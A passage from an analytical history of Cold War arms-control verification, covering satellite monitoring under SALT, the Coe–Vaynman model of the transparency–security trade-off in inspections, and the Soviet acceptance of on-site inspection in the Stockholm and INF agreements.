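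The Americans did not much want the inspections either. Officials in Washington worried that inspectors checking for new kinds of warhead would learn how American warheads worked and how they got past defences. They decided that opening the relevant factories was not in the country's interest, and also that they could not judge Soviet compliance without opening them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that inspection was too dangerous for both sides, even though it would have made the freeze verifiable. (At one stage the Soviets themselves proposed inspecting declared missiles and the plants that made them, so they may have had their own doubts about American compliance.)

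The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which stopped both sides from starting new fixed ICBM launchers and limited missile submarines. Neither agreement used inspectors. According to the State Department text in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the American government had done a lot of research on how to check an agreement without entering Soviet territory.

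Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of SALT I in 1972, after the 1964 freeze proposal had failed. They call an agreement like SALT I a *closed deal*, because each side can check it through its own monitoring without the other having to open itself to anyone. But Corona satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, before the freeze failed. By 1972 the pictures had improved, and the Americans were asking for something different. The freeze would have covered the missiles themselves, which a satellite could not reliably count, whereas SALT I covered the silos and submarines that launched them.

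The balance of forces had also changed. In the middle of 1964 the Soviet Union had a little over 200 ICBM launchers, and a freeze would have kept it permanently behind. By the time of SALT I it had 1,618 and the United States had 1,054. Kokeyev and Androsov attribute serious talks mainly to this new balance. Satellites and the new balance were probably both necessary, because Washington would have kept demanding inspectors if it had no satellites, and Moscow would have had little reason to stop building if it still lacked its new missiles.

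### Permission to watch

The first paragraph of Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted in full in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, commits each side to use its own national technical means to check compliance. The usual condition applies that these means must respect international law, which ruled out spy planes.

In the second paragraph, each side promises not to interfere with the other's technical means when they are operating in this way. Shooting down or blinding a satellite that was checking compliance would therefore have violated the agreement. In the third, each side promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". A state could not, for example, start hiding its silos under camouflage. But the promise did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always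 built its submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

This amounted to legal acceptance of a kind of spying. In the early 1960s Soviet officials had called reconnaissance satellites tools of espionage and claimed the right to destroy them. They softened their position once they had useful satellites of their own. Shearer thinks the Soviet Union in effect gave up its demand for a ban when it signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and he describes SALT I as a complete reversal. The satellites used to count silos for the treaty also photographed everything else, and each government had now promised not to interfere with the other's satellites while they were being used for the count. Neither government drew much attention to this. The agreement does not mention satellites, and the United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978.

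In 1955 the Soviet Union refused to let American planes photograph its territory, but in 1972 it promised not to interfere with American satellites doing so. This was a smaller concession than it seems, because American satellites were already passing over the Soviet Union and Soviet ones over the United States. The Soviet Union also did not have to admit any foreign inspectors.

### What a satellite could not count

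An American analyst could count silos because each was a large hole that took a long time to dig. Kokeyev and Androsov say satellites would have spotted the secret construction of even one silo or missile submarine. Heavy bombers were also visible when parked in the open.

A closed silo might or might not contain a missile, though, and more missiles might be stored elsewhere. SALT I allowed both sides to keep old missiles after replacing them. This mattered because many Soviet missiles were "cold-launched", meaning that gas pushed the missile out before its engine lit. This left the silo more or less intact, so a crew could load another missile into it. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that followed, would have made the Soviet Union dismantle 250 launchers but let it keep their missiles and warheads.

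Factories were even harder to monitor. Satellites could photograph the outside of a missile plant but could not show how many missiles it made, so the treaties set no limit on production. The same was true of warheads, which were small and were kept indoors or on top of missiles.

Satellites could also miss large things. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the big radar near Krasnoyarsk went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to search there. It also quotes a declassified 1986 CIA memo reporting that Soviet concealment had become more extensive since SALT I. Dewey was arguing for much stricter treaties and picked the evidence accordingly, but a promise not to hide things is difficult to enforce when the only way to check it is to look for what someone may have hidden.

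### More warheads on each missile

The most damaging consequence of counting launchers was that both powers could multiply their warheads without breaking SALT I. The agreement counted each launcher as one, however many warheads its missile carried. In June 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs), warheads that travel on one missile and then separate to hit different targets. The Minuteman III, fired from a silo, carried three, and the Poseidon, fired from a submarine, carried nine or ten. The Soviet Union soon deployed MIRVs too.

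Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy at most 500 enemy missiles and has none of its own left. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at every enemy silo by firing only 200 missiles, using 2,000 warheads to destroy 10,000. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

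Shearer blames much of this on counting launchers instead of warheads. A limit on warheads would have reduced the incentive to put many on each missile, since the same number spread over more missiles is harder to destroy. The launcher limits also discouraged countries from returning to single-warhead missiles. A country that replaced a ten-warhead missile with a single-warhead one would have given up nine warheads without being allowed any extra launchers.

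The Americans were already deploying MIRVs two years before SALT I, and both sides would have built some anyway because several warheads on one missile cost less than several missiles. But SALT I left MIRVs as the obvious way to keep expanding, and negotiators could not easily have prevented this by limiting warheads. According to Dewey, they counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without the inspections that Moscow refused.

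### The counting rules of SALT II

SALT II, signed in Vienna in June 1979, was an attempt to limit warheads without looking at them. It gave each side the same overall limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits inside it:

| Weapons covered by SALT II | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
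| Launchers of MIRVed ballistic missiles | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

Negotiators solved the warhead problem by counting warheads in flight tests. Radars and other sensors could track a test and show how many warheads a missile released, and no general would want to depend on a missile with an untested load. Under SALT II, neither side could test or deploy an existing type of missile with more warheads than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The Soviet SS-18 could lift many more than ten warheads, but its legal maximum was ten because it had not carried more in a test.

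This rule was sensible but gave the Americans only an upper limit on paper. They still could not see what was on a particular SS-18 in its silo. In 1987, according to Dewey, the United States was not sure whether the missile carried 10 or 14 warheads.

Other rules made weapons easier to tell apart from a distance. Launchers for MIRVed missiles had to have features that distinguished them from other launchers. A bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles had to look different from one carrying ordinary bombs, and the difference had to be related to the bomber's function, so painting it differently was not enough. Each side also had to give notice of many of its missile tests.

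Making weapons visible to satellites could be expensive. The Americans planned to move their new MX missile among many shelters, so that a Soviet attacker would not know which ones to hit. But Soviet satellites had to be able to confirm the total number of missiles, so the designers added openings in the shelter roofs, barriers to slow movement and rules about storage. Shearer estimates the cost of these measures at several billion dollars and says that inspectors would have been cheaper. The Soviets could already count the MX from public sources, so the main purpose of the spending was to set a standard for any similar Soviet system.

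The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments mostly kept to it until 1986. According to Soviet figures published the following year, the two SALT agreements led the Soviet Union to dismantle 616 launchers and bombers and the United States 290. This equipment was old, and both sides were adding warheads at the same time. Podvig and Woolf point out that some of the treaties did little more than confirm forces that the two countries would probably have chosen anyway. This helps explain why imperfect monitoring was tolerable, since a country has little to gain by cheating on a treaty that requires few sacrifices.

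### The argument in the mid-1980s

In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to let American observers onto its territory. A 1974 treaty had limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The two governments then needed rules for *peaceful nuclear explosions*, which engineers hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals, because such an explosion could also be a disguised weapons test. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, set the same 150-kiloton limit for each explosion and allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons. It also let observers from the other side bring their own measuring equipment to certain sites before, during and after an explosion.

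The concession was limited, since the visitors would have gone to engineering sites, not missile bases, and neither country ratified the treaty until 1990. The delay was partly because Americans doubted they could accurately measure the power of Soviet weapons tests from a distance under the 1974 treaty. Shearer found this ironic, because the 1974 treaty included an exchange of data that would have made the measurements more accurate, but the exchange could not begin until that treaty was in force.

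Talks on a complete test ban also resumed in 1977. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that any of them could request an inspection in another's territory, and that the country asked could refuse if it gave reasons. The United States then asked for ten advanced seismic stations in the Soviet Union and offered ten of its own. Moscow was willing if Britain also accepted ten on its territories. Britain offered one, and the talks ended in November 1980 without a treaty. Kokeyev and Androsov later wrote that the Soviet refusal of inspections was by then an "anachronism", since the country was no longer the weaker side.

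In his 1984 monograph, Shearer called reliance on satellites and other remote sensors "a dead end". Launchers had served for a while as stand-ins for warheads, but newer weapons such as cruise missiles did not need such large, obvious launchers. He thought most Americans had learned to dismiss inspection because they assumed the Soviets would refuse it, although arms control officials were showing new interest in it.

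Shearer wanted the United States to ratify the treaties of 1974 and 1976 and to make offers without asking for anything in return, such as inviting Soviet officials to watch crews dismantle old Titan II launchers. If the Soviets refused to reciprocate, the United States would at least have set an example and embarrassed them. He saw some hope in the Soviet Union's new equality with the United States and in a younger generation of leaders, but he expected progress to be slow.

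The arms control official who sent the monograph to the CIA's director in August 1985 thought it contained "a number of good ideas", but still doubted that a deal which needed inspectors was worth having. SALT had avoided the need for inspectors by limiting only what the Americans could see, which left out warheads. A government that refuses any deal it cannot check from orbit avoids depending on its rival's cooperation, but it must accept whatever the rival builds out of sight.

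The official expected the problem to "go on unresolved for a long time". Thirteen months later the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of military exercises on its territory.

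## When does a state gain by letting inspectors in?

Two rivals who expect to match each other's weapons could save money by agreeing not to build them. Coe and Vaynman, who put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, ask why such agreements are so rare. They argue that the inspections needed to check for cheating may show a rival too much. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let its rival inspect.

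In 1951, four years before Eisenhower's speech at Geneva, the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to declare all their forces and let inspectors check the figures. The analysts were convinced that the Soviet Union would take part in bad faith, but they thought the United States might still learn more than the Soviet Union at first, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about America than America knew about it. Later stages would be more dangerous because Soviet inspectors would get closer to the research, manufacturing processes and new weapons in which the United States was ahead. The analysts therefore wanted inspectors to check "numbers, types, sizes" and little else, even though this would also limit what American inspectors learned.

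In a passage of the estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the analysts listed what any visitor would learn incidentally, such as the state of the economy, the standard of training and how well crews maintained their equipment. The United States wanted to limit its own risk and to force the Soviet Union to reveal as much as possible, and the analysts called these aims "largely contradictory". Soviet diplomats made a similar point publicly in 1959, telling the United Nations that what inspectors learned before disarmament was complete "might be used to the detriment of national security".

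Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of when it prevents an agreement.

### The model

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something they can divide between them. B may arm, and A may watch. (In practice both states usually do both. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results carry over, and that a severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent a deal.)

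In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. All of these actions count as conflict in the model, and they end the bargaining. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can also spend money on a secret attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new weapons in bargaining. If it fails, A may find out, and B can try again.

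State A is more likely to find out what state B is doing if B lets inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn what to target or whom to recruit, so admitting them can improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Without a deal, B tries to arm and stays closed to inspectors. It does so because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not because it needs to hide the attempt, which A already expects. A state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors for the same reason, as Coe and Vaynman argue Iraq did before the 2003 war, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

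This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together. In each period, the two states divide something worth 1. Both value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, so all the periods together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | δ | 0.9 |
| Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | k | 0.1 |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | λ | 0.2 |
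| Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed | τ | 0.5 |
| Value of conflict while B is closed | | 5 for A, 4.2 for B |
| Value of conflict once B has armed | | 1 for A, 8 for B |

With these numbers, A would do better to fight than to let B keep arming, so the two end up in conflict unless they make a deal. Conflict leaves them with a combined 9.2 out of a possible 10. A deal would save the other 0.8, the surplus S.

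### When spying is enough

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm and admits nobody. A can use the surplus to reward B for keeping the promise. B loses this reward if A detects an attempt to arm, and also if the attempt succeeds, since B's new weapons end the deal. The deal can hold if B's expected loss from cheating is at least as large as its expected gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here W = 8 is B's conflict value once it has armed, and V = 4.2 is what B has left if A catches it. The right-hand side, B's temptation to cheat, is 0.584. If spies detect half of all failed attempts, the left-hand side is only 0.432, so B would cheat and A would not make the deal. The two sides are equal when the chance of detection is about 0.76.

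Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. Their first corollary is that the two states will make a closed deal if and only if A's own monitoring meets it. The requirement rises if B can arm quickly or would gain a great deal by arming. A ban on nuclear weapons is therefore harder to monitor in a country with an advanced nuclear industry than in one that would have to start from nothing.

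### When inspectors can make up the difference

In an *open deal*, the watched state also allows cooperative monitoring. Inspectors must raise the chance of detection from 0.5 to the level that deters cheating, without giving A too large an advantage in a conflict.

Suppose that limited inspections change the conflict values to 5.1 for A and 4.1 for B. The transparency requirement rises slightly, to about 0.80, because A now has a better alternative to the deal and B has less to lose by cheating. The most A will offer B falls from 5 to 4.9. If the inspectors can detect four attempts in five, B will not cheat in secret.

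B could also expel the inspectors and then start arming. A would know immediately but would no longer have inspectors in the country when it responded. Measured from the next period, this option is worth λ × 8 + (1 − λ) × 4.2 − k/δ to B, or about 4.85. A can attack while B is still open, which is worth 5.1 to A. These add up to 9.95, so a deal worth 10 can give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it.

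More thorough inspections might raise A's conflict value to 5.4. The two alternatives would then add up to 10.25, so no division of 10 could satisfy both states. Either A would use what its inspectors had learned or B would shut them out, however good they were at detecting cheating. In this example, A's conflict value can be at most about 5.15. Inspectors therefore have to improve the chance of detection by 30 percentage points while improving A's prospects in a conflict by no more than 3 per cent, a limit called the *security requirement*.

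Another corollary is that if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, some level of inspection, not necessarily perfect, will always support a deal. Coe and Vaynman think this is true even if B is very tempted to cheat, because thorough enough inspection would leave A no worse off than without a deal. A third corollary is that when inspections do reveal more, and spying isn't enough, an open deal will occur if and only if the trade-off is mild enough for some level of inspection to satisfy both requirements.

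The claim that harmless inspections always make a deal possible assumes that the model's periods are short enough for A to react before B gets far. If B's chance of arming in one period were 0.25 instead of 0.2, B's temptation to cheat would be about 0.76, but B would lose only 0.72 if detection were certain, so no inspection could make the deal hold.

How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of stopping a country from building nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, needs inspections at a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning this material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, because the work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. They also expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive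 government whose army runs the sites than for an open government that has civilian firms run them.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate that tells A only whether B is complying would avoid the trade-off. But both states would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it.

### Battleships and bombers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on arms talks between the world wars. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the large warships of the main powers. Both were closed deals, with no provision for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it could fight. The British Admiralty thought in 1932 that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". A navy might slightly exceed its tonnage limit undetected,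 but the Admiralty expected to notice any large excess. The treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up men it had already trained. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Photographs could show roughly how many military aircraft a country had, but revealed little about its reserves or how many more it could produce in wartime.

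Inspectors could have found out more. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament closely, and even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, admitted that the system had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and a cabinet committee heard in 1933 that inspections would show the French that this promise was worthless. The Americans worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

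Much of this evidence comes from internal British papers, so the officials were probably not inventing their fears to win a negotiation. But the case doesn't fit the model perfectly. In the model, B fears that its rival will exploit what inspectors learn, whereas a good part of the British concern was about losing a friend's confidence. Inspections also succeeded in Germany, but the victors had imposed them on a defeated country, which Britain was not, so that success shows only that inspectors could do the job.

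Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another possible explanation, that governments wanted to ban weapons suited to attack and keep those suited to defence. Governments discussed the distinction, but each tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

### Two features of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. For example, a warship looks different from a cargo vessel, while an airliner of the 1930s might become a bomber. Distinguishability depends on size and appearance, whether the same factories make both versions, where armed forces keep their equipment, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces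 and the civilian economy use the technology.

In the model, if a technology is hard to distinguish, the watching state needs more inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, each extra bit of inspection reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves into groups, and some technologies moved between groups as they developed.

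| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, combat aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows that difficulty telling civilian from military uses need not by itself prevent an agreement. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so an inspector at one learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, during talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors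 to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb and would then have less reason to attack.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it, and by the 1980s armed forces and businesses were using satellites for purposes ranging from aiming weapons to shipping. Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, saying that it was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

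Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of high integration and poor distinguishability a "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. Only five of their technologies belong there: spacecraft, drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology and motor vehicles. The only agreement they found covering any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems. Five technologies are a small basis for a prediction, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology does not decide the outcome alone. They also disagree somewhat with Coe and Vaynman about SALT I, attributing the end of American demands for inspectors partly to Soviet missiles becoming easier to tell apart from space rockets, not just to better satellites.

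### Who decides what is adequate?

The Reagan administration claimed that nobody could verify a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons, and SIPRI cites this as a case where verification may have been a convenient excuse. A government may raise verification problems because it wants an agreement that works or because it wants no agreement, and the official record of a negotiation often looks the same in both cases.

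In her history of the test ban talks, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) finds that governments agree on verification when influential people at home and abroad want a treaty and think that checking it will not cost too much. Opponents of a treaty make the real difficulties worse by demanding terms that the other side is unlikely to accept. On this view, politics largely settles how much checking counts as adequate. Her history runs up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not an American priority, even if someone found a satisfactory way to verify it.

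There is other evidence that officials used verification this way. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) found that the talks between 1982 and 1990 on new checks for the unratified test treaties of 1974 and 1976 produced better procedures, but also that people had misused technical arguments to promote a political agenda. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered too dangerous to accept, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave Washington with the moral high ground.

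American officials argued about this tactic in 1984, while preparing a proposal on chemical weapons. The office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department replied that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself, since Soviet inspectors could then enter secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

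Coe and Vaynman reply to Gallagher that hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much damage cheating could do, so hawks want more inspection. If inspection revealed no secrets, they argue, each government could accept as much of it as the most suspicious hawk on either side demanded, and the domestic argument would end. The argument continues because that much access would be dangerous. They add that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out a deal.

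This is a good answer to a sceptic who could be satisfied. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, points out that whether people judge a treaty to be verifiable depends on what they assume about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses to it. The model includes most of these factors, but it assumes that A and B both know all the numbers. Officials in Washington disagreed about those numbers for decades and had no agreed way to settle them.

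The reply is much weaker against someone who does not want the agreement. An official who thinks the country needs to build and test new warheads will not support a test ban just because inspections have improved. The model leaves such people out. In it, each state acts as a single person and always gains by saving the cost of arms. In a real government, some people's budgets, careers and strategies depend on spending that money.

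The two explanations can also reinforce each other. According to a commentary on AI agreements in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, protecting secrets leaves some doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents might use that doubt to demand more assurance, which would expose more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman are probably right that the trade-off limited which weapons states could control and how. The CIA's analysts in 1951 and the Admiralty in 1932 were writing in secret for their own governments, so they had little reason to pretend. Public complaints about espionage are weaker evidence, because a government that wants no agreement has good reason to make them. Gallagher's argument better explains why a government pursues an agreement at one time and not another.

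Politics can also change how dangerous inspection seems. The conflict values in the model are estimates, and in a secretive state they are often made by the military, which has its own reasons to keep inspectors out. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders had concluded by the time of the INF Treaty that their armed forces were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

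## Why did the Soviet Union accept inspection in 1986 and 1987?

Soviet commanders had more to hide than waste. In January 1984 a conference of 35 states opened in Stockholm to discuss ways of reducing the risk of surprise attack in Europe. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, that the Soviet Union could afford to announce its military exercises in advance. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent one. Five black arrows ran into West Germany, and hatching along the frontier marked the areas where Soviet forces would make dozens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov said they would not wait for the enemy to attack, as in 1941. They practised attacking, so they could not let outsiders watch. Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, retells the story from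 Grinevsky's own account. (CSBMs are confidence- and security-building measures, such as announcing exercises.)

In September 1986 Grinevsky accepted an agreement that let foreign officers inspect exercises inside the Soviet Union.

### Gorbachev's programme

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. On 15 January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In its first stage the two powers would halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the General Staff, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, had a small group working on it in secret. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops would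 count for more. Gorbachev took the plan much more seriously. According to his spokesman, Andrei Grachev, adopting a plan the military had written let him "trap" the generals into supporting deep cuts.

Many American officials dismissed the announcement. The director of the US arms control agency told President Reagan that it was "largely propaganda", according to documents published in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Reagan liked the idea, but his formal reply addressed only the medium-range missiles. On 24 February American negotiators in Geneva proposed eliminating these missiles worldwide, with data exchanges and on-site inspection.

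The Soviet negotiators called the verification proposals "premature" and did not mention on-site inspection, although Soviet leaders were speaking well of it in public. This account comes from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff history prepared for the Senate.

On 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. The talks in Geneva resumed twelve days later with no sign of a new Soviet approach to verification. In June the Americans suggested a working group on verification, but the Soviet side wanted to settle the reductions first and discuss verification afterwards, which was more or less what Molotov had said in 1955.

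Soviet scientists moved faster than the diplomats. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The first station was running by July. Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on where to put a few unmanned stations, but now Americans were running one themselves, close enough to record explosions at the site. They had no Soviet tests to record at first, because Gorbachev had suspended testing the previous summer.

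### The Stockholm agreement

The first official concession came in Stockholm, after more than two and a half years of talks and a final three weeks of hard bargaining. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* gives the main terms, which applied from the Atlantic to the Urals:

| Size of exercise | What the host had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Announce it 42 days ahead |
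| More than 17,000 troops | Invite observers from the other states |
| More than 40,000 troops | Announce it at least a year ahead |
| At least 75,000 troops | Announce it at least two years ahead |

States invited observers to exercises they had announced. If a state suspected that another was massing troops without announcing it, it could demand to inspect the area, and the other state had to let the inspectors in and provide an aircraft. The conference spent many hours on procedures to ensure that the host's pilot would fly the inspectors where they wanted to go.

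No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, and each had to come from a different state. The United States could therefore inspect the Soviet Union at most once a year, which was hardly enough to rule out a surprise attack. Lundin, a junior diplomat in the Swedish disarmament department during the talks, thinks the principle mattered more than the inspections. For the first time, the Soviet Union had agreed to let foreign officers enter its territory to look at its armed forces without asking permission each time.

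The Soviet Union had also accepted unequal terms, because the agreement covered American troops in Europe but not the United States itself. American negotiators refused to give notice of naval movements because the US Navy wanted complete freedom of action. Some Western commanders were also uneasy about letting observers watch reinforcements arrive in West Germany.

*Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) credits Gorbachev, Grinevsky and Eduard Shevardnadze with pushing inspection through in Moscow. Shevardnadze, who had become foreign minister in 1985 with no diplomatic experience, listened to his subordinates and gave negotiators more freedom than his predecessor, Andrei Gromyko, had allowed. The KGB and the General Staff opposed inspection, but the three men overrode them. Lundin describes the orders that the military leadership received in 1986 as "harsh".

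### From Reykjavik to a separate treaty

Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev promised to accept whatever verification was needed to remove American doubts, according to a Boston Review essay on his nuclear policy. The two leaders agreed in principle that each side would keep 100 warheads on medium-range missiles, none of them in Europe. They also agreed to exchange data, to let each other watch the destruction of missiles, and to inspect the remaining ones. But Gorbachev would not sign unless Reagan confined work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build missile defences, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

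In December the Soviet negotiators still accepted the principles of verification but avoided the details. On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum recommending a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. Yakovlev's argument was mostly about the American political calendar. He said Gorbachev had to sign something smaller soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the offer on 28 February. The military saw the offer as giving in to Reagan, but at first nobody wanted to oppose Gorbachev openly.

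Soviet military leaders opposed Gorbachev's decision in April 1987 to include the SS-23, a new missile known in Russian as the Oka, in the treaty. He and Shevardnadze agreed to this when the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, visited Moscow. Soviet crews had tested the missile only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Savranskaya and Blanton find from the transcripts that Akhromeyev, who would normally have attended, was absent when the leaders discussed shorter-range missiles and arrived after the talk had turned to other weapons. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime".

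On 28 May Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and remove other opponents of the treaty. In July he agreed to give up all missiles of the ranges the treaty covered, in Asia as well as Europe, and on 8 December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

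### Missiles in garages

Unlike the silos counted under SALT, an SS-20 travelled on a vehicle and could leave its base. A satellite might photograph a launcher in one forest on Monday and a launcher in another on Thursday, and analysts would not know whether they had seen one or two. When the vehicle was at its base, it stood in a roofed garage that hid it from satellites. American ground-launched cruise missiles were even harder to spot because they were only about six metres long and were carried in closed containers on lorries.

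As with silos, counting launchers would not have given the number of missiles. In January 1985 the United States knew of at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases, and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 654 missiles. The difference had already caused trouble in the talks in 1983, when the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to scrap surplus missiles in Europe but his negotiators meant only one missile for each surplus launcher. The Americans refused because the Soviet Union could have kept stockpiling the rest.

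A complete ban was easier to verify than a limit. The Reykjavik formula would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s, so to prove a violation the United States would have had to show that there were more than 33. Under a ban, a single SS-20 found anywhere after the destruction period would be a violation. The Americans told the Soviet negotiators several times that eliminating the last 100 warheads would simplify verification.

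A ban did not solve every verification problem. In October 1987 the Soviet side disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not limit. An inspector could not easily tell the two stages apart by eye. The United States had more or less decided that it no longer needed inspectors at the factory gates, but the Soviet side revived the idea and offered to let Americans live beside the plant at Votkinsk. It also agreed to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases on request so that satellites could see inside.

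### Washington gets cold feet

In March 1987 the United States asked for short-notice inspections of suspect sites, in addition to inspections of declared sites. Although people called this "anytime, anywhere", each country would have had a quota of such inspections and could have used them only at facilities that the two governments owned or operated. That covered practically every Soviet factory but left out the many American missile plants that belonged to private companies. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April also covered private plants and American bases in other countries.

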